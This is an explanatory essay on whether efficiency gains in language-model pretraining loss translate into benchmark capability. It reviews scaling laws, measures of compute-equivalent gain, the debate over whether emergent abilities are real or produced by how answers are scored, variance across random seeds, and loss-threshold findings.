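# Whether pretraining-loss efficiency gains translate into downstream task capability

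## Pretraining loss and how efficiency gains are counted

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. Developers create one chiefly through pretraining, in which they run the network over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. The pretraining loss measures the quality of those predictions on text held out of training, and a lower loss is better. The loss falls in a regular way as developers use more compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed in training (measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP).

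Compute is expensive, so much research aims to reach the same loss with less of it, through better network designs, training algorithms or data. Researchers usually express these gains in compute, so a method that reaches a given loss with a third of the compute counts as a threefold gain. Users of language models, however, want correct answers, working programs and finished tasks. It is a separate, empirical question whether a model that reaches the same loss as another with less compute also has the same abilities.

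### What the loss measures

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually follows. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 nats (the unit of the natural logarithm), and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61. The average over a text of T tokens is the cross-entropy loss:

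L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

Many papers instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, e^L. A loss of 2 nats per token is a perplexity of 7.4, which is about as uncertain as a random pick among seven tokens. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that a perfect model has a perplexity of 1, and a model that spreads its probability evenly has a perplexity equal to the size of its vocabulary.

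Some texts are harder to predict than others, so two losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, tested models on books, Wikipedia and other text unlike their training data. The losses on these texts fell in step with the loss on text similar to the training data, but differed from it by a roughly constant amount.

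The tokenizer matters as well. *Parameter Golf* (2026), a study of a competition to build very small models, gives the figures for two vocabularies: with 1,024 tokens, each token covers about 2.4 bytes of text, and with 8,192 tokens, about 3.7. A model with the larger vocabulary has to predict more text at every step, so its loss per token is higher even when its predictions are just as good. The usual correction is to count bits per byte:

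bits per byte = L / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

Two models that both score 1.2 bits per byte would have losses of about 2.0 and 3.1 nats per token with these two vocabularies.

Bits per byte does not remove the problem entirely. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, computed it for untrained models, which should all score the same because they have learned nothing. Instead, the score varied with vocabulary size and was best at about 24,000 tokens on English web text. They also examined trained models that shared a 24-layer design and a set of documents but used 85 different tokenizers. Bits per byte correlated weakly with task scores on all four benchmarks they checked, and the strongest correlation, on arithmetic word problems, was −0.30. An equal-loss comparison, which matches two models on loss and then tests them on tasks, should therefore hold both the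 text and the tokenizer fixed.

### Scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of a well-proportioned model falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by some 3.4%. Their formula has no floor, although they noted that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor in. They trained over 400 models and described the loss as a function of the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

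L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. It should correspond to the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty that would remain for an ideal predictor. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite model, and B/D^β is the penalty for training it on finite data.

Training compute is approximately C = 6ND. If developers choose N and D so as to minimise the loss for a given C, both penalties shrink as the same power of compute, and the law becomes simpler:

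L(C) = E + K/C^γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β)

The term K/C^γ is the reducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues published incorrect constants because their fitting procedure stopped too early and the paper rounded the results. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and obtained E = 1.82, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, which makes γ about 0.18. Kaplan's exponent of 0.05 is smaller because it applies to the whole loss, including the floor. Near 10²⁰ FLOP, a reducible loss that falls with exponent 0.18 makes the whole loss fall with an exponent of about 0.05.

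These curves are more reliable within the range of the data than beyond it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Hoffmann formula predicted the loss of larger runs poorly, and that its errors grew with the gap in compute.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

A scaling law lets researchers translate any improvement into compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out the procedure:

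1. Train a model with the old method and compute C, and measure its performance.
2. Train a model with the new method and the same compute C, and measure its performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ at which the old method would reach the new method's performance.
4. Divide: the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

Performance can be measured by loss or by a benchmark score, and the estimated efficiency gain can depend heavily on which is used. Davidson and colleagues warn that a technique that matches the effect of five times the compute on one benchmark may not be as useful overall as five times the compute, since extra compute tends to improve performance across tasks.

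Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP using methods with a compute-equivalent gain of three has an effective compute of 3×10²⁴ FLOP.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used this idea to estimate how quickly pretraining methods have improved. They gathered published results from about 200 papers, added 25 evaluations of their own, and kept about 231 models with known perplexity, size, training data and date. The test texts were two collections of Wikipedia articles, WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, and the older Penn Treebank. They then fitted a version of the Hoffmann law in which parameters and data become more effective every year, so a model from 2020 counts as larger than an identical model from 2015. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4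 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year.

Extending this trend over 2014 to 2023 implies a total gain of about 22,000 times. Ho and colleagues are rightly cautious about that figure, since no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000 times. Their method also cannot separate better training data from better use of the same data, and it leaves out every improvement made after pretraining. Another problem is that the laboratories with the most compute may also have had the best methods. Parker Whitfill, whose critique Gundlach and co-workers at MIT cite, argues that correcting for such correlations could reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

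In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT (2025) removed well-known innovations from small transformers (the standard network design since 2017) and measured how much compute efficiency was lost. Together, the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They then compared transformers with the LSTM, an older recurrent design. The transformer's advantage was about 8-fold at a high loss and 29-fold at a lower one, and it grew with scale. A compute-equivalent gain is therefore better understood as a function of compute than as a fixed property of a method. Their models had at most 29 million parameters, so the very large gains they infer for modern training runs are extrapolated far beyond the scales they tested.

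### Small differences in loss

Under the scaling laws, loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small error in matching two models' losses produces a large error in the estimated compute difference. In an invented example, the reducible loss is 0.50 nats and falls with an exponent of 0.05. Tripling the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 3^(−0.05), or 0.947, which leaves 0.473 nats. The threefold gain lowers the loss by only 0.027 nats and the perplexity by less than 3%. An error of 0.01 nats in the matching would look like a 1.5-fold difference in compute.

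The constants from Besiroglu and colleagues give a similar result. Their exponent is steeper, but little reducible loss remains in a large model. A compute-optimal run of 2×10²⁵ FLOP has about 0.08 nats left, and a threefold efficiency gain removes about 0.015 nats. An error of 0.01 nats would then correspond to roughly a doubling of compute. This conversion is uncertain at such a scale because the equation was fitted to models with at most 16 billion parameters.

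Differences of this size can accompany visible differences in ability. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their law by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The corrected equation gives a loss of 2.00 nats for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a gap of roughly 0.026 before rounding. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks, and led by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The lower loss may not explain all of that lead, since the models also differed in size and amount of training text. But if two models that supposedly match in loss are actually 0.02 or 0.03 nats apart, a difference of a few points between their scores proves little about the method.

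Such errors are easy to make because measured perplexity depends on the tokenizer, on how the evaluators prepare the text and on how much earlier text the model receives. Ho and colleagues roughly estimated that the yearly drop in loss from longer contexts alone may have been 10 to 60% as large as the drop from algorithmic progress.

### From equal loss to equal ability

The step from an efficiency gain to a gain in ability consists of two claims:

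1. The new method reaches the loss of a larger, costlier model with less compute.
2. A model with the same loss has the same abilities.

Researchers can check the claim about compute by measuring losses at the relevant scale, but they need separate tests on tasks to check the claim about abilities. It is reasonable to expect the second claim to hold at least approximately, because text contains arithmetic, arguments and computer programs, which a model cannot predict well without learning something about how they work. But the loss is an average over all tokens, so two models can have the same loss even if one is better at recalling names and dates and the other at following a chain of reasoning. Researchers have found some methods that favor recall and others that favor reasoning.

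Forecasters often assume that efficiency gains in pretraining loss carry over to abilities. A newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed for a given level of capability. One of its main pieces of evidence is a chart by Gundlach and colleagues that shows only validation loss, and the essay treats lower loss as higher capability. That simplification may be reasonable, but it needs testing.

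Some forecasters expect a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do research that makes training more efficient, and the more efficient training produces better AI researchers. This loop requires the efficiency gains to make AI systems better at writing code, designing experiments and completing long projects. A forecast that multiplies physical compute by a loss-based gain assumes that a threefold improvement in software increases these abilities as much as tripling the hardware. The forecast will be too fast if the new methods mainly help models memorise facts, and too slow if they help reasoning more than the loss indicates. The same assumption underlies the worry that small groups will soon be able to afford to train models with dangerous abilities that were once limited to the richest laboratories.

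### Base models and benchmarks

A base model is one that has been pretrained but not trained further. Most products are fine-tuned models. Davidson and colleagues define fine-tuning as additional training after pretraining, usually on far less data and often to bring out specific skills or tendencies. It typically uses less than 1% of the original training compute, but its effects can be very large and very uneven across tasks. They estimate that the fine-tuning that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT improved instruction following as much as increasing training compute more than 3,900-fold would have, but gave no improvement on many other language benchmarks.

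Pretraining loss describes the base model, so researchers measure what a pretraining method contributed by comparing base models or by fine-tuning both models in the same way. The prompts should match too, because prompting can also raise scores. According to Davidson and colleagues, adding a few solved examples to the prompt improved scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, at least as much as using 26 times the training compute would have.

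Five benchmarks recur in this research:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer exam questions in 57 subjects, each with four options | The right option has the highest probability (25% by guessing) |
| HellaSwag | Choose the most plausible of four continuations of an everyday scene | The right continuation has the highest probability (25% by guessing) |
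| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | The written answer matches an accepted one |
| GSM8K | Solve primary-school arithmetic word problems in several steps | The final number is right |
| HumanEval | Write short Python functions from a description | The code passes a set of tests |

TriviaQA mostly measures recall of facts, GSM8K measures multi-step reasoning, and HumanEval measures programming. MMLU mixes knowledge with reasoning. HellaSwag is the closest of the five to pretraining, because the task is to recognise how a text continues. None of them involves work that lasts for hours.

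Schaeffer and Koyejo describe how evaluators can score multiple-choice benchmarks using either the letter of each option or its full text. In both cases, accuracy depends only on how the options compare with one another, whereas the loss depends on the probability of the correct answer. A model that gives the correct letter a probability of 0.02 and each of the others 0.01 answers correctly with a loss of 3.9 nats on that token, while a model that gives the correct letter 0.4 and a wrong one 0.5 answers incorrectly with a loss of only 0.9 nats.

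## Whether sudden gains in ability come from the scoring

Pretraining loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but scores on some tasks stay near zero or chance over a wide range of compute and then rise sharply. If these jumps reflect real changes in ability, a threefold efficiency gain could have no effect on one model's ability at a task but sharply improve another's. If they come from how researchers score answers, the same gain should bring gradual improvement at every scale. The dispute has centred on multi-digit arithmetic and on BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 language tasks.

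### The claim

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By their definition, nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the trend in the smaller models' scores. They gathered examples from published results on several model families, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. Four of their curves show the pattern:

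| Task | Model family | Largest model near zero or chance | Next model, clearly above | Ratio of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction, two-digit multiplication | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion parameters, 1.2×10²² FLOP | 13 billion, 2.3×10²² FLOP | 2 |
| The same arithmetic | LaMDA | 29 billion, 2.3×10²² FLOP | 68 billion, 1.2×10²³ FLOP | 5 |
| MMLU exam questions | Chinchilla | 7 billion, 8.5×10²¹ FLOP | 70 billion, 5.6×10²³ FLOP | 66 |
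| Word in Context (does a word have the same meaning in two sentences?) | PaLM | 62 billion, 2.9×10²³ FLOP | 540 billion, 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP | 9 |

The Word in Context result had already misled researchers. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when its prompt contained one solved example, and its developers suspected the network's design or training objective was at fault. PaLM later succeeded with the same basic design and about eight times the compute.

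*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of this debate by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports accuracies on three-digit addition of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. The jump from 8% to 80% spans more than a tenfold increase in both size and compute. Developers trained only a few sizes in each family, so a gain described as "sudden" often happened somewhere between two widely spaced models.

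Wei and colleagues recognized that the scoring might explain part of the sudden gains, because a test that gives no credit for a partly correct answer can hide steady improvement. They measured the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it fell even among small LaMDA models whose scores were close to chance. However, they could not predict from the falling loss at what scale the scores would start to rise.

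### How exact match turns a smooth curve into a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, developed that suspicion into a mathematical model. Its steps are as follows:

1. Assume that the loss per answer token, ℓ, falls smoothly as models grow, for example as a power of the number of parameters.
2. Convert the loss into the probability of getting one token right: p = e^(−ℓ).
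3. Suppose that the answer has n tokens, and that the test counts it as correct only if every token is right. This rule is exact match.
4. If errors on different tokens are independent, the probability of a fully correct answer is pⁿ, or e^(−nℓ).

The exponent n produces the jump. For an answer of ten tokens, the formula gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per answer token (nats) | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
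|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

A model whose per-token accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.70 has learned a good deal, but its score rises by less than three points. The smaller improvement from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 24 points. Counting wrong tokens instead would show progress at every step.

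Small tests make gains in ability look even more sudden. A model with a true score of 0.1% will usually get every question wrong on a 100-question test, so its developers record a zero and conclude that it cannot do the task at all.

The assumption of independent errors is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. Some sums are easier than others, so a model tends to make most of its errors on the hard ones, and more answers are entirely right than the formula predicts. This changes the numbers but not the general shape of the curve.

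### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first asked four GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy rose sharply with model size when the answer had four or five digits. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or change to get the correct answer, and found gradual improvement. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer, as expected from the formula.

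Next they examined the published BIG-Bench results. Jumps that reflected changes in the models should appear under any reasonable way of scoring a task. Of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench, at most five showed possible emergence. In a list of emergent results that Wei had annotated by hand, more than 92% came from only two metrics, exact match and the usual all-or-nothing multiple-choice grade. They also rescored LaMDA's outputs on some of the multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the right option, 0 for the rest).

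In the last test, they deliberately produced apparent emergence in image models, where nobody had reported it. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average reconstruction error fell smoothly with size. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly as the networks got larger. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed the same effect when a test required several correct classifications in a row.

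These tests show that scoring can create a jump and that it probably created many of the published ones, but they don't show that it created all of them. Schaeffer and colleagues state that their paper does not rule out emergent abilities, and they could not query several of the models for which others had claimed such abilities.

### Problems with the explanation

Berti and colleagues object to edit distance as a measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724. If each digit is a token and a model answers 2,724, its answer is one edit from correct but off by 7,000. A model could reduce its edit distance by learning what sums usually look like, with the right number of digits and a plausible last digit, before it could add. The smooth curve would then reflect real learning, but not necessarily of addition.

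They also criticise the statistic used to search BIG-Bench for jumps. It divides the total rise in score by the typical change from one model to the next, and by their account the 2023 analysis required a value above 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would give a value of only 8.5, although most readers would call the last step a jump. This criticism weakens the count of five metrics out of 39 but not the figure of 92%, which comes from the hand-made list.

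Wei and colleagues rescored three BIG-Bench tasks with metrics that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference text. The jumps remained, and Berti and colleagues cite results of this kind as evidence against the scoring explanation. But results from BLEU and ROUGE are weak evidence, because Schaeffer and colleagues simulated both metrics and found that they, too, fall sharply when the error rate per token rises a little. BLEU, for example, multiplies the match rates for single words and for phrases of up to four words, so a low rate for long phrases pulls the whole score down. Jumps in the loss itself, or in the probability of a single token, are better evidence, and experiments that compare models by pretraining loss have reported thresholds under such continuous scores.

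Data from large collections of models support the view that ability improves smoothly with size. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang of two snapshots of a public leaderboard, one with 1,186 models and the other with 4,569. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition with model size. However, the leaderboard mixes models with very different data and training, and a curve fitted to all of them would blur any thresholds that fall at different sizes in different model families.

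Even if the scoring explanation is right and the underlying ability improves smoothly, task scores can still be hard to forecast. Suppose researchers extrapolate from small models and expect a large one to get 95% of tokens right, but it gets 90%. For a ten-token answer, they would forecast an exact-match score of 60%, but the actual score would be 35%. For a 100-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 99% to 99.9% raises the score from 37% to 90%. Researchers also need to detect the small models' progress, which is difficult when the scores are below the noise of the test.

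Users may also need the whole answer to be correct. A payroll total with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong token may not run. Exact match is therefore often a fair measure of usefulness, even though it gives no credit for partly correct answers. If a firm finds a model useless at 10% accuracy and valuable at 90%, that change is real, even if the probability of each correct token rose steadily in between.

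### Multiple-choice tests and the wrong options

Exact match cannot explain jumps on multiple-choice tests, where the answer may be a single letter. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the difficulty to the wrong options. They tested five families of open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, and followed each question through the steps that turn a probability into a score:

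1. The model gives the right option some probability, out of everything it could have written.
2. The evaluator divides this by the total probability of all the listed options.
3. The evaluator marks the question correct if the right option has the largest share.

At each stage they measured how closely the result for a single question followed training compute across the models of a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the first probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. After the division, this was true for only about 40% of questions. Accuracy was even less predictable.

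The damage occurs at the division because it brings in the probabilities of the wrong options, which affect accuracy but not the loss on the right answer. As compute grew, the probabilities of the right and wrong options tended to rise together, but for a given probability on the right option, those on the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. These fluctuations do not cancel out over a benchmark, since moving probability between two wrong options changes the score only when one of them is close in probability to the right answer.

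A model's loss on the correct answer can fall without changing its score on a multiple-choice question. In a hypothetical example, a model has to name the capital of Australia, and the options include Canberra and Sydney. It first learns that the answer should be an Australian city, which raises the probability of both names. The loss on "Canberra" falls, but the model may still prefer Sydney. The score changes only when the model learns to tell the two apart. Wei and colleagues had found a similar pattern in three of their multiple-choice tasks. The average log-probabilities of right and wrong responses moved together across the smaller models, then separated at the scale where accuracy rose.

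The Brier score, which removed LaMDA's jumps in the 2023 paper, did not solve this problem. It is continuous, but it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, and Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024 that it followed compute no better than the shares it is calculated from. Switching to a continuous score therefore does not guarantee that test performance can be forecast. A method that lowers pretraining loss could raise the probability of every plausible answer without changing the test score.

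### The same training run with a different random seed

The argument so far treats each model size as having one score, but models of the same size can score differently because a random seed sets their initial parameters and the order of their training data. Most scaling studies train one model at each size, whereas Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*.

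Their main task was addition, with the answer's digits written in reverse order and hints marking each digit's position. They trained small transformers on numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that had learned the longer sums and one that had mostly failed. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs and their average score both rose gradually over most of the range. A chart with one run per size could therefore show either a sudden breakthrough or a steady climb, depending on the seeds.

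To check whether exact match had created the two groups, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer. The groups remained. They also found a minimum capacity, with successful runs first appearing at three layers when they varied depth and at two attention heads per layer when they varied width. (An attention head is a component that selects which earlier tokens to draw on.) Single-layer networks of every width scored perfectly on sums of the trained lengths but failed on longer ones, so a test on familiar text alone would have missed the failure.

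They found the same division in pretrained language models, though in a more artificial experiment. They took the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random values, and trained it further on mixtures of news text and MMLU-style questions, with 80 runs for each mixture. With 5% questions, most runs scored near zero because they failed to answer in the required format. With 10%, one group of runs stayed near zero and another reached the guessing level of 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around that level or higher. A model three times as large needed fewer questions to reach that level reliably. The division at 10% was statistically significant even when they measured loss on the answers, but the 80 training losses formed a single smooth cluster.

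Much of this MMLU result concerns learning to answer with a letter, and it comes from a damaged and repaired model rather than 80 full pretraining runs. It also depends on training with test-like questions, which can raise a benchmark score without improving the model elsewhere. The addition result is cleaner but comes from tiny networks on one synthetic task. Neither result shows how much random seeds matter for a model of current commercial size.

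More recently, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a public family of ordinary language models with copies saved throughout training. They used ten random seeds for each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One test gave the model a sequence of numbers that had begun to repeat and asked for the next one. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this, but all ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between seeds of the same size.

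In the training runs Baherwani and colleagues plotted, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose abruptly between two consecutive checkpoints. Exact-match scoring over many tokens cannot produce that jump, because the measure is the probability of a single token. The jump coincided with several attention heads attending to the right earlier tokens. When the researchers copied only the later attention patterns into the earlier checkpoint, they recovered most of the improvement. This is good evidence of a sudden internal change, but for narrow skills in small models, tested mostly on single prompts.

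A model can gain individual skills abruptly while its pretraining loss falls smoothly. Predicting a large body of text takes many skills, and if the model acquires them at different times, the loss averaged over all tokens falls gradually. The same averaging may explain why scores on broad benchmarks tend to improve more steadily than scores on single tasks.

### Steady returns or thresholds

The two views lead to different expectations for a method that saves compute. On the scoring view, the method raises the probability of correct tokens at every scale, and the gain in points depends on the model's starting score. Suppose that a threefold efficiency gain lowers the loss on answer tokens by 18%, as an exponent of 0.18 would imply if the loss had no floor. Under the exact-match formula, scores on ten-token answers would rise from 0.1% to 0.3% for a weak model, from 11% to 16% for a stronger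 one, and from 35% to 42% for one stronger still. Researchers who tested the method only on the weakest model would wrongly conclude that it had no effect on the task.

On the threshold view, an efficiency gain has either a large benefit or none. GPT-3's arithmetic scores rose at about 2×10²² FLOP. If a threefold efficiency gain counts fully towards that threshold, a run of 10²¹ FLOP would still fall short, with effective compute of 3×10²¹ FLOP, but a run of 10²² FLOP would cross it, with 3×10²².

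It is less certain whether the gain counts fully. Zhao and colleagues' results with single-layer networks suggest that some abilities require a minimum depth regardless of the loss on familiar text, so a method that reaches a given loss with a shallower network could do worse on tasks that need those abilities. Thresholds can also fall. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models stayed near it. The PaLM model used slightly less compute than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. Better data and a different treatment of digits are possible reasons, but nobody has tested them separately, and the comparison did not match the models on loss.

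Wei and colleagues also plotted MMLU scores for Gopher and Chinchilla against perplexity on Wikipedia text, and the curves looked much like those against compute. They warned that this similarity might not continue. Perplexity and compute moved together in these models, so the data could not separate their effects. A new technique might improve perplexity without the usual increase in size and compute, as happens with an efficiency gain.

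For a broad benchmark, steady returns are the more reasonable expectation, given the leaderboard results and the number of skills the test combines. For a single narrow skill, a threshold is quite possible, and chance may decide which runs cross it. Suppose 30% of runs acquire a skill under an old method and 50% under a new one. If researchers train one model with each method, the new one will appear better in 35% of comparisons, worse in 15%, and the same in 50%. Comparing two single runs at equal loss can therefore hide a real improvement in a narrow skill, or show a loss of ability that would disappear with more seeds.

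## Models of different sizes compared at the same loss

A developer can reach the same pretraining loss with a small model trained on a lot of text or a larger model trained on less. If loss is enough to predict ability, the two models should get the same benchmark scores. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* by training models of several sizes and comparing them at matching losses.

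They give two reasons why the scores might have differed. First, the average loss may differ from the loss on a benchmark's answers. Second, if the corpus contains nothing like the question, the model has to generalise, and how well it does so could depend on its size as well as its training loss.

### Three sizes on one curve

Du and colleagues trained transformers with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. The two smaller models were each trained on 3 trillion tokens and the largest on 2.5 trillion, so the largest run used about 18 times as much compute as the smallest. All three had the same corpus (four parts English to one part Chinese), the same tokenizer and a design close to that of LLaMA, Meta's family of open models. The researchers saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested each one on six kinds of task in both languages.

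The table gives correlations between score and loss across all checkpoints. Spearman's coefficient measures how consistently the score rises as the loss falls, and Pearson's measures how closely the points follow a straight line. For both, −1 is a perfect negative correlation.

| Task | English benchmark | Spearman | Pearson | Chinese benchmark | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
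| Trivia questions | TriviaQA | −0.996 | −0.994 | NLPCC-KBQA | −0.984 | −0.982 |
| Choosing a continuation | HellaSwag | −0.996 | −0.994 | ClozeT | −0.986 | −0.985 |
| Reading comprehension | RACE | −0.977 | −0.963 | C3 | −0.988 | −0.993 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | −0.978 | −0.988 | CLUEWSC | −0.947 | −0.972 |
| Exam questions | MMLU | −0.804 | −0.903 | C-Eval | −0.831 | −0.884 |
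| Arithmetic word problems | GSM8K | −0.975 | −0.874 | GSM8K-Chinese | −0.948 | −0.829 |

Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss, and on each benchmark the points from all three model sizes fell on one curve. When they plotted the same scores against compute, the sizes fell on different curves on most tasks. Loss therefore predicted ability better than compute did.

They used training loss rather than held-out loss, but this probably makes little difference. About 93% of the documents appeared only once in training, so nearly all the text was new to the model when the loss was measured on it.

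A checkpoint from the middle of a run differs from a finished model because developers usually lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) towards the end. Du and colleagues therefore trained 28 more models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule. Their results also fell largely on common curves. However, all 28 models stayed close to chance on MMLU, C-Eval and the two versions of GSM8K, so this check cannot show how exam and arithmetic scores improve.

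The correlations cover whole training runs, during which scores change enormously, so a small gap between model sizes would hardly affect them. If scores ranged evenly from 0 to 60 and fell in a straight line as loss rose, but one model size always scored three points more than another at the same loss, the correlation would still be about −0.996. A difference of roughly three points matters when researchers judge a modest efficiency gain.

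Two public model families gave similar results. For Pythia, Du and colleagues computed the losses of the published checkpoints and found that scores on each of six tasks followed a single curve against loss, regardless of model size. For LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, they read losses and scores off the charts in Meta's paper. Most points again shared a curve, but the 65-billion-parameter model scored worse than smaller models at the same loss during about the first 10% of its training, when its loss was above 1.8. They suggest that Meta may have smoothed the plotted curves, which would distort the early points most, but they had no checkpoints to test this.

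### The loss threshold

Scores on eight of the twelve benchmarks improved steadily from the start of training. On the other four, MMLU, C-Eval and both versions of GSM8K, all three models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. This loss threshold helps explain the weaker correlations on these benchmarks, since at losses above it, scores only fluctuate around chance while the loss keeps falling.

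The four benchmarks that share a threshold cover only two kinds of task, which makes their agreement less striking. GSM8K-Chinese is a translation of GSM8K, and C-Eval is an exam collection much like MMLU. Du and colleagues attribute the delay to the difficulty of the tasks. They compare MMLU with RACE, which also consists of multiple-choice exam questions with solved examples in the prompt, but supplies the passage containing the answer. RACE scores rose from the start. This comparison also makes it less likely that the models failed on MMLU merely because they had not learned to answer in the required format.

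Du and colleagues propose a new definition: an ability is emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. If η is the threshold and L the loss, the score above chance is

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise,

where f rises as L falls. With a fixed amount of training data, the loss depends on the number of parameters N as L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would still have. The ability then appears at

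N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

A threshold in loss therefore becomes a threshold in model size, like those Wei and colleagues collected. The required size is sensitive to the exact loss threshold. In a hypothetical case where η is 0.5 nats above L∞ and α is 0.35, lowering η by 0.1 nats would multiply the required number of parameters by 1.9.

### Answer probabilities and the Brier score

To check whether all-or-nothing scoring had caused the threshold, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The probability of the correct option stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold, then rose. The Brier score, for which lower is better, began to improve earlier, which might suggest that the models were learning to answer the questions all along.

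Du and colleagues explain the early improvement with two hypothetical models that give the same answer whatever the question. The correct answers in these benchmarks are spread evenly over the four letters. A model that always gives A a probability of 1 gets a Brier score of 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, or 1.5 on average. A model that always gives each letter a probability of 0.25 gets 0.75. The second model has half the error of the first, but it has learned only that the four letters are equally common. A Brier score therefore indicates knowledge of the answers only when it is below 0.75, and the models they tested did not fall below 0.75 until they reached the loss threshold.

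The same reasoning may apply to the BIG-Bench tasks on which Schaeffer and colleagues made jumps disappear by switching to the Brier score. Du and colleagues suspect that the published values had been divided by the number of options. If so, random guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25 on the four tasks, and only the largest model did better. Because this depends on an assumption about how another team processed its results, the flat probability of the correct option is firmer evidence that the threshold on MMLU does not come from the scoring.

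### What a fixed recipe can test

The single curve has an important condition, which is that the models shared nearly the whole recipe, meaning everything about a training run except its scale. Du and colleagues changed the number of parameters and tokens but kept the same data, tokenizer, architecture and optimizer (AdamW).

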